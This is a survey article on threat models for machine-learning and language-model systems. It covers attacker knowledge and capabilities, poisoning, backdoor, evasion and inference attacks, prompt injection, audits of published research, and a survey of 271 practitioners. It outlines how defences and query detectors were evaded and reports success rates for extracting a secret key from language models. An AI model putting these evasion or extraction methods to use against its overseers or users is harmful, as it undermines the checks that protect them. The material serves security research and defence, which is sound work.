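# Threat models for AI systems and the criticism that they are impractical

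## What a threat model for an AI system contains

A threat model is a statement of who might attack a system, what they want, which parts of the system they can reach and what they can do there. Engineers and researchers judge the system's security against that statement. The practice is older than machine learning, but attackers have more options against a system that contains a trained model. Besides breaking into the servers, they can tamper with the model's training data or give the model inputs chosen to make it fail.

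Calling a model secure means little without specifying the attacker. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of research on attacking machine learning, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe a detector for malicious PDF files that Šrndić and Laskov proposed in 2013. Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector, and their most aggressive method got only 0.025% of the malicious files past it. They attributed this to the detector's nonlinear design, which seemed too hard to invert mathematically, but their method was suited to linear classifiers. Biggio's group then devised an attack that follows the gradient of a nonlinear classifier (the direction of change in the input that moves the classifier's score fastest). Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that PDF detectors of this type were vulnerable. Both findings are valid because they assume different attackers.

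As a remedy, Biggio and Roli propose testing a model against attacks of growing strength and plotting how fast its accuracy falls. A tester can then claim that accuracy will drop by no more than δ if nobody changes the input by more than ε. The claim may be false, but it is clear what would refute it, namely an attack that stays within ε and lowers accuracy by more than δ.

### Two uses of the term

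In a research paper, the threat model is a set of assumptions about the attacker. Researchers fix these assumptions to compare one attack or defence with another on equal terms. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, treats "threat model" and "attacker model" as synonyms. It cautions that the attacker such a model describes is hypothetical and "may not have any bearing on attackers out there in the real world".

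Engineers more often talk of threat modelling, in which a team draws a diagram of its product, lists what an attacker could go after and decides what to do about each item. *ISADM* (2025), which proposes one method, presents threat modelling as a guide to where an organisation should spend its security budget. The resulting threat model should also state its limits. According to *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025), security engineers state what a system guarantees, against which threats and under what conditions, and also, at least implicitly, which threats it does not protect against.

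The criticism that threat models are impractical means different things for research papers and engineering teams. Critics say research papers assume attackers that real systems seldom face. This criticism applies less to an engineering team, because the team starts from its own product. The team needs to know whether threat modeling finds the important threats and whether it is worth the time.

### Goal, knowledge, capability and strategy

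Research papers usually describe an attacker by goal, knowledge, capabilities and strategy. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) uses these four categories, as do Biggio and Roli.

There are three classic attacker goals. Violating *integrity* means getting particular wrong answers from a system that otherwise works normally, such as getting one malicious file past a filter. Violating *availability* means degrading the system until its legitimate users can no longer rely on it. Violating *confidentiality*, which some authors call privacy, means learning something secret about the model or its training data. Researchers also distinguish an attacker who needs one specific error (a cat labelled as a dog) from one who will settle for any error. They usually call the first kind of attack "targeted", but Biggio and Roli use that word for attacks on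 particular samples or users, so its meaning depends on the paper.

These three goals are kinds of damage to a system. Attackers rarely want an integrity violation for its own sake; a spammer, for example, wants people to click on a link. A threat model for a product therefore has to identify what the attacker ultimately wants, such as money, data or a wrong decision, and then which kind of damage would help achieve it.

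Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as four components, θ = (D, X, f, w): the training data D, the features X that the model uses, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. A "white-box" attacker knows all four. A "gray-box" attacker typically knows the features and the kind of algorithm, but not the training data or the parameters. Such an attacker can gather similar data, train a substitute model on it, craft attacks against the substitute and hope that they also work on the real model.

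"Black-box" is the least precise of these terms. Apruzzese and colleagues report that most literature uses it for an attacker who knows nothing. Biggio and Roli object that nobody attacks from complete ignorance. An attacker who knows what a classifier is for has a fair idea of its training data, and needs at least a rough idea of its features. For example, padding a malicious program with code that never runs does not help against a detector that watches programs as they run. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a black-box attacker as one who does not know the system's details but can submit inputs and see the resulting labels. The attacker may have a query budget, which limits the number of submissions.

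Capability covers what the attacker can change. Some attackers can alter the training data, while others can alter only the inputs that a finished model receives. Both face constraints. Altered malware, for example, must still do harm to be useful to its author. Gilmer and colleagues describe a range of constraints on inputs. Under the strictest, the attacker receives an input they did not choose and may make only changes that no human could detect. Looser rules let the attacker alter it visibly as long as its content survives, supply any input that looks genuine, or supply any input that carries a required payload. Under the loosest, the attacker can submit any input. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a person who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get it past an automated copyright filter. Viewers must be able to follow the fight but will tolerate cropping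 or a re-filmed television screen, so the changes don't need to be invisible.

Strategy is how the attacker puts knowledge and capability to use. Biggio and Roli express it as an optimisation problem. Let S be the samples with which the attacker starts, Φ(S) the set of all versions of them that the attacker is able to produce, and A a score for how well an attack serves the goal. The best strategy is then

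S* = arg max A(S′, θ), over all S′ in Φ(S).

An attacker's strategy is to choose, from the changes they can make, the one they expect to work best given what they know. The gradient attack on PDF detectors is an example.

This scheme has no separate heading for access. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), for instance, defines knowledge as what the attacker knows or has access to, and puts submitting inputs and observing outputs under capabilities. This is harmless in a paper that studies one attack on one model, but it causes trouble with a product, where one person may know a model's architecture in detail from a publication but be unable to query it, while a paying customer can query it without knowing its internals. It is clearer to state access separately for each component (training data, parameters, inputs,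 outputs) and record whether the attacker can read, change or query it. Capability then means what the attacker can do with that access, given limits on queries, money, time, skill and the share of data they can alter. Who has access also matters, and Grosse and colleagues separate employees and clients from third parties, meaning anyone else.

### Six attacks and a later arrival

Before language models became common products, six attacks drew most of the research. In *poisoning*, the attacker alters training data to make a model worse in general. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker trains the model to misbehave when a chosen trigger appears, for example to classify a stop sign with a certain mark as a speed limit sign. *Evasion* changes an input so that the model handles it wrongly, without changing the model itself. *Model stealing* copies a model's function or parameters by observing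 its answers. *Membership inference* determines whether a particular record was in the training data, and *property inference* determines overall characteristics of that data.

Grosse and colleagues tabulated what an attacker needs for each attack. This version of their table groups the entries by what the attacker must know, alter or observe.

| Attack | Must know | Must alter | Must observe | Goal violated |
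|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, by changing samples | Training data; sometimes parameters | Training samples; sometimes labels | Nothing | Availability |
| Poisoning, by flipping labels | Training data; sometimes parameters | Training labels | Nothing | Availability |
| Backdoor | Training and test data; sometimes parameters | Training samples and test inputs; sometimes labels | Nothing | Integrity |
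| Evasion, white-box | Test data and parameters | Test inputs | Nothing | Integrity |
| Evasion, black-box | Test data | Test inputs | Sometimes outputs | Integrity |
| Model stealing | Sometimes test data | Sometimes test inputs | Outputs | Confidentiality |
| Membership inference | Test data | Sometimes test inputs | Outputs | Confidentiality |
| Property inference | Parameters | Nothing | Nothing | Confidentiality |

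"Test data" here means whatever the model receives once it is in use. A backdoor attacker needs access twice, first to plant the trigger and later to present it, although they can also plant it by publishing a corrupted model and waiting for someone to build on it. Property inference, in the form the table describes, requires only the parameters, so a company can prevent it by keeping them secret. An attacker who can download a model also has no need to steal it by querying it repeatedly.

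The rows are simplifications, especially the one for model stealing. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025), a study of how researchers design and evaluate model stealing attacks, reports that the assumed attackers vary greatly and that the field has no common threat model for these attacks, as it does for evasion. The names of attacks also vary. Grosse and colleagues use "attribute inference" and "property inference" for the same attack, while *SoK* (2026), a survey of attackers who combine several attacks, counts attribute inference and distribution inference separately. *SoK* also lists 74 papers on reconstructing training data, which is not among the six attacks in the rows.

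The main addition since then is *prompt injection*, which is text placed in a language model's input that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of the operator's. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the text. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves the text in a web page, an email or a document, and the model processes it while working for somebody else. An indirect attacker may therefore have no account on the system and never see an output. Prompt injection also fits badly into a table with one goal per row. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, lists the indirect form under availability, integrity and privacy, and the direct form under those three and misuse.

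### The model and the system around it

Every row of the table concerns a model, but people rarely deploy a model by itself. In the simplest system Apruzzese and colleagues describe, a preprocessing step cleans or converts an input, the model produces a result, and further steps turn that result into the system's output. Real systems have branches, and in many tools that watch networks for intruders, traffic that matches a known attack signature never reaches a model. Filters, accounts, connected tools and human reviewers are also part of the system. An attacker's access to the system can therefore differ a good deal from their access to the model, and their easiest way in may not be through the model. Gilmer and colleagues say of their own subject that studying a model's errors may miss what matters for a system's security if an attacker can reach their goal more easily without causing those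 errors.

How much an outsider sees also depends on the type of system. Apruzzese and colleagues call a system open if its source code is public, and closed if users can submit inputs and see outputs but cannot look inside. They call a third type "invisible", because people may not know that the model has judged their behaviour. An employee whose traffic sets off an alarm on the office network may find out much later or never, and so will struggle to learn how to avoid the next alarm.

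A model works on numbers, so a preprocessing step must convert each real object into a list of them. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) call the set of real objects the *problem space* and the set of number lists the *feature space*. They write the conversion as a function φ that maps an object z to its features x = φ(z).

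In feature space, an attack is an optimisation problem. Suppose the attacker wants the model to assign class t, and let f_t(x) be the highest score among the other classes minus the score of t. The attacker looks for a change δ, within the applicable limits, that minimises f_t(x + δ), and succeeds once this value falls below zero. If the input is a program, the result is only a list of feature values, and the attacker still has to find a program that has them. The feature mapping φ generally can't be inverted, because several programs can share the same list and some lists match no program. The problem is less obvious with images, because their features are close to being the pixels themselves.

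Pierazzi and colleagues name four constraints that an attack on real objects must meet. The attacker must have the necessary transformations available, and the altered object must keep its function (malware must still be harmful), look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive preprocessing. An earlier attack on Android malware detectors failed to meet the last constraint. It added entries to an app's manifest, the file that declares the app's permissions and other details, and a preprocessing step that looks for unused permissions could remove them. Meeting all four constraints is harder than editing a model's numerical inputs, but Pierazzi and colleagues did so by transplanting code between programs. Using a dataset of about 170,000 apps, they evaded a well-known Android malware classifier and its hardened version, taking a few minutes per app on average.

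Engineers use a *data flow diagram* to keep the whole system in view. It shows a product as a set of processes, data stores and outside parties, with an arrow wherever data passes from one to another. For an AI system, the diagram would include the source of the training data, the preprocessing step, the model, any tools it can call and the people who act on its output.

A *trust boundary* is a line on the diagram that marks where data passes between parts that different people control, or that deserve different degrees of trust. For example, a file uploaded by a stranger crosses a trust boundary when it enters the system. Engineers examine these crossings most closely, and can use methods such as STRIDE, a checklist of threat types, to decide what questions to ask about them.

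Trust boundaries are harder to place when the product contains a language model. According to *ThreMoLIA* (2025), which proposes a threat-modelling method for such products, teams that apply ordinary software-security practice to them are likely to overlook or mishandle threats specific to machine learning. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, argues that a threat model can treat the model as an asset to protect, a control that protects something else, or a threat actor. A language model may act as a threat actor if it reads a stranger's email and follows the instructions in it, which is a reason to draw a trust boundary at its output as well as its input.

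## Audits of published research and the case against its threat models

Critics of research on attacks against machine learning have five complaints about its threat models. They say researchers give attackers more access and knowledge than real attackers have, test models apart from the systems around them, measure manipulation in ways that don't match what attackers do, ignore what an attack costs, and use key terms inconsistently. An audit of 88 papers supports the complaints about isolated models, cost and terminology, but it gives no figure for how often researchers give attackers too much access.

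### Invisible changes and knocked-over stop signs

Gilmer and colleagues set out the complaint about manipulation in 2018. They were writing about defences against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. More than fifty papers on such defences used nearly the same rules. The attacker receives an input x, drawn at random from the data, whose correct label is y. They may add any change δ whose size stays below a limit ε, and they look for the most damaging one:

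δ* = arg max L(x + δ, y), over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚ < ε.

Here L is the model's loss, a number that rises as its answer gets worse. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel when p = ∞ and the straight-line distance between the original and changed images when p = 2. Researchers then report how often the best change they found makes the model give a wrong answer.

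Few real attackers work under these limits. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real situation to fit each of their five levels of constraint on an attacker's input, which range from invisible changes to no limits. Spammers and malware authors can write whatever they like as long as it carries their payload. Someone who posts compromising pictures to harass a person needs that person to stay recognisable. A thief can show a stolen phone's face-recognition camera anything. Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing case of an attacker who needs the change to be invisible. An attacker may prefer a subtle change, because it is easier to deny or takes longer to detect, but can fall back on an obvious one. The norm is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet for most images it is a large change by the norm.

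The attacks that the defence papers use as examples tend to have easier alternatives. A common example is subtly altering a stop sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. An attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car's designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, because signs blow over. Altering a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it only guarantees that a person will review the photograph, whereas a retractable cover would hide the plate from the reviewer too. At a checkpoint with both a guard and a face-recognition camera, a good mask is better than patterned glasses that fool only the camera.

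Gilmer and colleagues also describe an attacker who changes nothing and hopes that the model will get an ordinary input wrong. Every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to this because each made some errors on ordinary data, and many increased those errors. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how much this matters. He thought the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models.

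Gilmer and colleagues' experiment on handwritten digits is harder to dismiss. The best defence at the time had withstood many attacks that kept to its limit of 0.3 on the change to any pixel. When they ignored that limit and altered the background, leaving the digit legible, the model's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the model, after a median of six queries and with no knowledge of the model.

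This criticism was narrower than some later versions. Gilmer and colleagues exempted older research on spam, malware and network intrusion, some of which had justified its limits on the attacker. They also explained that the norm rule began as a toy problem, which its inventors chose because it made evaluation easy. The inventors hoped a solution would carry over to other problems, but the best solutions did not.

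### What the audit of 88 papers counted

Apruzzese and colleagues covered a broader range of research. They went through the roughly 1,550 papers that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021 and kept the 88 on attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Two team members independently read each paper and answered twelve questions about it, then compared their answers.

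The 88 papers covered a narrow range of subjects. 89% considered only deep learning (neural networks), and 63% ran experiments on images. Only 5% considered malware, phishing or intrusion detection, although attackers are active in these areas. The choice of algorithm also affects the threat model, because some methods, such as decision trees, have no gradients for an attacker to follow.

Apruzzese and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the papers tested a single model without building any other part of a system (a line in their own summary appears to give this figure the wrong way round). Only 20% experimented on a real system, even counting popular public models that people use in real applications. None of the real systems was of the "invisible" kind, which researchers can seldom get permission to study. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that each paper is legitimate taken individually,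 but they are concerned about what the field as a whole leaves out, such as the several layers of defence that a spammer on Facebook has to get past.

The complaint about cost applied less to the later papers in the study. Overall, 27% of the papers did not mention cost, but the share that measured it in some way rose from under 30% in 2019 to over 60% in each of the next two years. Researchers usually counted queries or computing time and often left out the attacker's own time and expertise, which can matter more. In one evasion contest, the entry that used the fewest queries took far more working time than a rival's.

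The audit's evidence is weakest on attackers' access. Apruzzese and colleagues recorded what each attacker knew about the model and its training data and which outputs the attacker could observe, but they did not draw trends from this because every paper set up a different scenario. When a paper described several attackers, they recorded only the weakest, so their table cannot show how often researchers assume a strong one. Their impression was that attack papers commonly limit the attacker's knowledge or queries, while most defence papers assume an attacker with perfect knowledge. If that is right, the complaint about excessive access applies mainly to research on defences, where assuming a strong attacker is easiest to justify.

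### One label, several attackers

Counting was difficult partly because the papers used the same words for different attackers. Apruzzese and colleagues quote definitions from several papers on evasion. Co and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture, parameters and training data. Shan and colleagues use the same term for an attacker who knows the architecture and parameters but has no access to the training data. Hui and colleagues describe almost the same attacker as Shan and colleagues do, but call the setting "gray-box".

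The meaning of "black-box" varies even more. Co's black-box attacker knows nothing about the model and has no similar data from which to build a substitute. The black-box attacker in a paper by Suya and colleagues already has models trained for the same task. They would have very different chances of success, because the second attacker can prepare an attack on a substitute before sending any queries. Suya and colleagues also write in one sentence that the attacker has "no access to the target model" and has "API access" to it, which presumably means that the attacker can submit inputs but can't see the model's internals.

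The labels also leave it unclear what the box contains. Researchers often call an attacker white-box for knowing everything about the model, even if the attacker knows nothing about the preprocessing in front of it and so has only limited knowledge of the system. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend dropping the box terms and stating whether the attacker has perfect, limited or zero knowledge of each component. They also recommend specifying exactly what output the attacker receives, since an attacker learns much more per query from a probability for every class than from only a final decision.

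### Papers on language models

The 88 papers date from before language models became common products. A later audit, *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), covers 72 papers on language models and security from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. Roughly half study the security and safety of language models themselves, and the rest use language models as tools, for example to find flaws in software.

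Fifteen researchers checked the papers for nine pitfalls, with two reviewing each paper. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers found or thought likely. This raises serious doubts about the reliability of the research, but most of the pitfalls have little to do with threat models.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Papers affected, including likely cases | Bearing on the threat model |
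|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Researchers train on scraped data without checking for tampering | 20 | Omits a possible attacker |
| Inaccurate labels | A language model labels the data and nobody checks the labels | 15 | None |
| Data leakage | Test data, or data unavailable in practice, gets into training | 47 | None |
| Model collapse | Researchers train on text that other models generated | 10 | None |
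| Spurious correlations | The model relies on features unrelated to the task | 22 | None |
| Context truncation | The input is too long for the model and loses its end | 24 | None |
| Prompt sensitivity | Researchers use one fixed or vague prompt throughout | 23 | Little |
| Surrogate fallacy | Researchers extend findings from some models to others without testing them | 34 | Misidentifies what the attacker faces |
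| Model ambiguity | The paper doesn't identify the exact model version | 62 | Leaves the target unclear |

The surrogate fallacy comes closest to the complaints about threat models. A researcher who breaks a small, openly available model and concludes that a commercial product is also vulnerable has tested an easier target than the one an attacker would face. To measure how much the target matters, Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret key, told them to keep it confidential, and tried to extract it with 16 types of attack, making about 1,000 attempts per model. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16.1% against a later version, and about 1% or less against three versions of GPT-4o. Compressing an open model to save memory, a common practice called quantisation, sometimes changed the results even more. In one distribution of CodeLlama,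 the success rate rose from 19% for the full model to 58% for a version compressed to 4 bits.

The data-poisoning pitfall is the opposite of the usual criticism, because researchers who train on unchecked data have assumed too weak an attacker. None of the nine pitfalls covers whether an attacker could get the access or make the number of queries that a paper assumes. The audit therefore neither supports nor weakens the claim that research on prompt injection, for instance, assumes unrealistic attackers.

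### The case for assuming a strong attacker

One good reason for researchers to assume powerful attackers is that information about a system can leak. Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which holds that a system should stay secure even if an attacker knows everything about it except the key. Information about machine-learning systems has leaked too. Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, left source code and credentials exposed on a misconfigured server. Proofpoint, an email security company, put its model's scores in the headers of scanned emails, and outside researchers used those scores to train a substitute model. A defence that works only while its design stays secret might have failed in either case.

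A strong attacker also covers weaker ones. Suppose that everything a weak attacker can do is also open to a strong one, so that the weak attacker's set of options, Φ_weak, lies inside Φ_strong. The best attack in the larger set does at least as well as the best attack in the smaller one:

max over Φ_strong ≥ max over Φ_weak.

A defence that limits the damage from the strong attacker therefore limits the damage from the weak one by at least as much, so the tester does not have to guess which attacker the system will face.

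In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of an input before passing it to the model. Its creators claimed that it cut the success rate of the best attacks on a standard image dataset from 29% to 11%. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) traced this result to a bug in the test code that prevented the attack from getting useful gradients. When Carlini changed one line, the defence's accuracy under attack fell to 0%. Sabre's creators revised the code three times, and each time Carlini undid the claimed improvement with another tiny change.

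One earlier warning sign was that, on a set of speech recordings, the model was right 83.6% of the time without an attack and up to 95.7% of the time under attack. Gilmer and colleagues call a related pattern "hardness inversion", in which a defence seems to do better against a strictly more powerful attacker, and treat it as evidence of an incomplete test. Another warning sign was that Sabre's creators reported an accuracy of about 93% on images when the attacker could change every pixel by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture solid grey.

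Sabre's creators replied that gradient-free attacks lay outside their threat model because it covered only white-box attacks. Carlini answered that an attacker who can compute gradients can also ignore them, so a white-box threat model includes black-box attacks. Carlini is right, because "white-box" describes what attackers know. Sabre's creators had treated it as a rule about which methods attackers may use.

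The argument works only if the strong attacker can do everything the weak one can. The attacker in the handwritten-digits research knew the whole model but could change each pixel only slightly. A person who draws a line across the image knows less about the model and can change pixels much more, so neither attacker can do everything the other can. Many threat models that researchers call "worst-case" assume an attacker who knows a lot about the model but whose changes to the input are tightly limited. A defence that passes such a test may still fail against an amateur who ignores those limits.

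Strong assumptions about attackers also allow for future change. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out powerful attackers targeting the models inside real systems, and an attacker who seems far-fetched now may become ordinary if attacks get cheaper. Two papers in their audit already put the cost of the queries needed to steal a model at a few dollars. Another, on membership inference, found that knowing a model's internals gave attackers much less of an advantage than earlier estimates suggested. These isolated results don't establish that attacks in general are getting cheaper.

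### What strong attackers cost defenders

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that these assumptions have held back research on defences. They say reviewers expect a defence to be nearly perfect, to withstand future attacks and to be built into the model, but accept attack papers that barely explain how anyone would carry out the attack. All 31 defences against evasion in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library for testing models, change the model either to filter out hostile inputs or to handle them more accurately. Ordinary security measures such as monitoring and account limits rarely appear.

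Eykholt and colleagues' main example is a 2023 paper about a hospital model that flags suspicious access to patient records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who wants to look at a record without being flagged and makes other requests as cover. The paper assumes that this person has white-box access to the detector. They ask how a nurse would get that access when IT staff run the detector, and how the nurse would hide the many queries needed to work out its parameters. An attacker from the IT department might have the access, but could then bypass the detector altogether.

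The attacker's knowledge of the access logs is another problem. With complete logs, the attack hid the target request 77% of the time and the covering requests 100% of the time. With partial logs, these figures fell to 70% and 25%. Eykholt and colleagues point out that even 30% of a week's logs comes to about 24,700 requests, while a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140 in a week. The comparison is rough because one patient can generate many requests and staff can watch their colleagues, but the gap is so large that the objection probably holds.

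Eykholt and colleagues call this one paper representative, but they don't count how many others share its faults. Apruzzese and colleagues read far more papers and found that attackers with limited knowledge were common in them. The two groups agree more closely about defences.

Eykholt and colleagues also tested attacks against a defender who can watch for them. An attacker searching for an adversarial example usually sends a series of nearly identical images, so the researchers added a detector that compares each query with the previous 50. They counted an attack as failed once the detector found a suspicious match. Without the detector, a gradient-based attack and a query-based attack each succeeded in all 100 trials against a model trained to resist them. With it, they succeeded in 7 and 13 trials, respectively.

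They then let the attacker send unrelated images between the hostile ones. When the gap between hostile images exceeded 35 rounds, the attacks nearly always worked again. A reviewer who assumes the attacker has perfect knowledge would call the defence broken. Eykholt and colleagues reply that the attacker has to guess the length of the detector's memory, risks discovery if the guess is too low, and pays for every extra query. They also acknowledge that their test had a single user, whereas a real attacker could spread the queries over several accounts.

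Apruzzese and colleagues had a similar argument with the reviewers of their own paper, saying it was unfair to reject a defence merely because it assumes an attacker without perfect knowledge, if that attacker is likely in practice. One reviewer thought it reasonable for a defence to assume that attackers can only send queries, but not for it to work only because they don't know what the defender is doing. This is a useful test, because limits on access can be part of a sound threat model if the defender can enforce them, for example by keeping the parameters on a server or charging for queries. The attacker's ignorance is harder to enforce. The query detector partly fails this test, because an attacker who learns how it works can get round it, but that attacker still has to send extra queries.

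### Robustness claims and priority lists

Much of the dispute comes from using one threat model for two purposes. To call a defence robust is to claim that no attack within certain limits will succeed, so one successful attack disproves it. It makes sense to test such a claim against the strongest attacker within those limits, as Carlini did with Sabre.

A company deciding what to fix first needs to know how likely each attack is and how much harm it would do. Ranking attacks by their worst case helps little, because an attacker with full access and unlimited queries can defeat almost any undefended model, so nearly every threat would rank at the top. The hospital paper, for example, gives the detector's developers good reason not to call it secure against someone who knows its parameters, but gives the hospital much less reason to spend money defending against that attack before restricting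 who can open which records.

In July 2022, two specialists argued about this on Twitter. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them at scale, forcing the attacker to rebuild their tools. Battista Biggio, whose group had devised some of the early attacks, answered that the group had wanted to show that certain designs, such as neural networks that read a program's raw bytes, were much less secure than others, and had never claimed to get past a complete antivirus product. Both could be right, because Berlin was talking about priorities and Biggio about robustness.

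Whether an assumption is realistic depends on how organisations expose their systems, which an audit of papers can't show. It is far-fetched to assume that a nurse has white-box access to a hospital's internal detector, but the same assumption is accurate for a product built on a model that anyone can download. Studying a model on its own is also less of a fault if many companies let outsiders query their models directly. Researchers would have to ask the people who build and run these systems how common such arrangements are.

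## A survey of 271 practitioners compared with six research threat models

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Companies had already reported cases of poisoning and evasion, but nobody knew how many companies let outsiders alter their training data or submit inputs to their models.

In the survey, each of the six classic attacks was possible against some systems, but researchers often assume the attacker has more data and more queries than operators allow. About a third of the systems were open to attacks that require only queries, while about one in twenty were open to attacks that require the model's parameters or direct access to its training data.

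### Turning assumptions into questions

Operators are much more likely to know whether a stranger can send their model an input than whether their system is vulnerable to membership inference, which many have probably never heard of. Grosse and colleagues therefore broke each attack down into the access it requires, asked about each kind of access in ordinary language, and counted the systems that met every requirement. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024), the slides for their conference talk, summarizes the method as deriving the most common threat models from research, collecting information from industry about access and data, and matching the two.

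To write this as a formula, let R be the set of components that an attacker must be able to reach, and Oᵢ the set that respondent i has opened to third parties. The share of systems that fit the threat model is

share(R) = (number of respondents i for whom R ⊆ Oᵢ) / 271.

A respondent who skipped a relevant question stays in the 271 but does not count as open, so missing answers lower the share.

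A backdoor attacker needs access twice, first to plant a trigger in the training data and later to present that trigger to the model. Grosse and colleagues asked whether third parties could access the training data and how many outputs they could query from the model over the whole time it was available. Of the respondents, 6.6% said third parties could access their training data, and only 4.7% allowed both that access and queries.

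To steal a model, an attacker has to see its outputs and usually has to choose its inputs. Third parties could see outputs in 44.5% of cases, and could also submit queries in 35.3%. In 4.1% of the sample, the parameters were also available, so an attacker would not need to steal the model.

An attacker could try the attack on a system that meets all the requirements, but the attempt may still fail. Grosse and colleagues had hoped to learn more about how difficult the attacks would be, for example by asking whether a model's features were secret. The answers to that question clustered around the middle of the scale, so the researchers did not use them.

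The survey uses "third party" narrowly. Respondents could describe a component as accessible to third parties, under access control, or not accessible, and the published figures count only the first answer as open. In an earlier version of the paper, from March 2024, Grosse and colleagues reported the other two separately. Anyone could get the parameters of 7.7% of the models, and people with a login could access those of another 25.8%. A company that lets its business partners download a model therefore counts as closed, although a partner could be an attacker.

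### The questionnaire and its respondents

The questionnaire was anonymous because companies may regard this information as sensitive. It had 43 questions: 13 about the respondent and their employer, 23 about an AI project and 7 about security. Almost all were multiple-choice or scales, which made it quick to fill in. Respondents who worked on several projects had to choose one and answer only about that one. They could give educated guesses for questions such as how much of the training data came from public sources. Grosse and colleagues took the last three questions, about attacks the respondent had experienced, from *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), an earlier survey of 139 practitioners.

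The researchers tested the questionnaire on six people with industry experience, who thought aloud as they filled it in. Three questions caused trouble, so the researchers rewrote them and tried the new versions on four other testers.

Grosse and colleagues recruited participants from 21 April to 6 July 2023, with an extra week for latecomers. They advertised on Twitter and LinkedIn, wrote to personal contacts and potential participants, and posted in Slack groups for AI practitioners. They offered no payment, to avoid attracting people who only wanted the money. Respondents did not need to know about security, but they had to handle models or data themselves, so the survey excluded anyone who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. The results therefore describe models that companies build or adapt, and the attacks covered do not include prompt injection.

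Of the 271 respondents, 201 answered every question and 70 answered some of them. Nearly three-quarters had worked in AI for more than two years. About half (51.7%) had models in production, and another 17.7% were getting models into production. Companies with fewer than 50 employees accounted for 34% of the sample, and companies with more than 1,000 for 28.4%. The industries represented included healthcare (15.5%), cybersecurity (13.7%) and the car industry (9.2%). Slightly over three-quarters of the companies had their headquarters in North America or Europe.

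### What outsiders could reach

The most common arrangement, chosen by 32.8% of the sample, let third parties submit queries and see the outputs but kept the training data and parameters closed. Another 25.1% allowed no access at all. Few respondents chose any other arrangement: 2.6% gave access to everything except the parameters, 1.8% to everything except the training data, and 1.8% to everything. A separate 25.1% left at least one of the four access questions unanswered.

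Grosse and colleagues also report that 7.4% allowed queries but did not show the outputs. This is probably a labelling error. If the label were right, at least 46.4% of the sample would have allowed queries, but the paper gives lower totals (39.5% in one place and 44.4% in another). The figures fit much better if these respondents showed outputs but did not accept queries. The difference matters because an attacker who can send inputs could attempt evasion even without seeing the results, but one who only sees outputs could not.

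The shares that met each threat model were as follows.

| Attack | What third parties must be able to reach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning, through direct data access | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor, through direct data access | Training data and queries | 4.7% |
| Evasion, white-box | Parameters and queries | 4.1% |
| Evasion, black-box | Queries | 34.6% |
| Model stealing by query | Queries and outputs | 35.3% |
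| Membership inference | Queries and outputs | 37.3% |
| Property inference | Parameters | 4.8% |

Membership inference and model stealing both need queries and outputs, but their shares differ slightly. Grosse and colleagues do not explain the difference, which is too small to change the overall findings.

These results support part of the complaint that researchers give attackers too much access. Black-box evasion was possible against about eight times as many systems as white-box evasion, so a paper that assumes white-box access describes few of the systems in the survey. The complaint is much weaker against papers whose attacker only sends queries, because a third of the sample allowed that. The 4.1% also covers only models that companies knowingly made available, and leaves out parameters that might leak.

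The shares also depend heavily on which question is used. In the March 2024 version, Grosse and colleagues judged query access by asking whether third parties could access the "test data", and found only 4.1% of systems open to black-box evasion. For the published version they used the question about the number of queries, which is closer to what an attacker needs. A practitioner could easily take "test data" to mean the samples a team sets aside to evaluate its model, and a company can keep those secret while accepting inputs from anyone.

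### How much training data an attacker could alter

Poisoning research often assumes that the attacker controls a large part of the training data. Grosse and colleagues took their figures from a review by Cinà and colleagues, which covered 16 poisoning papers and 32 backdoor papers. The attacker altered 10 to 30% of the training data in 13 of the poisoning papers and more than 30% in the other three. In the backdoor papers, the attacker altered 10 to 30% in 20 and less than 10% in the other 12.

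Hardly any operators give third parties access to their finished training set, but an attacker can also tamper with data before a company collects it. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked what share of the training data came from public sources such as the internet. Of the respondents, 30.3% used no public data and another 20.4% took less than a tenth of their data from public sources. At most 10.7% took 10 to 30%, and at most 30.3% took more. The last two figures are estimates because the answer options did not match the ranges in the research papers, and 20.7% of respondents did not answer.

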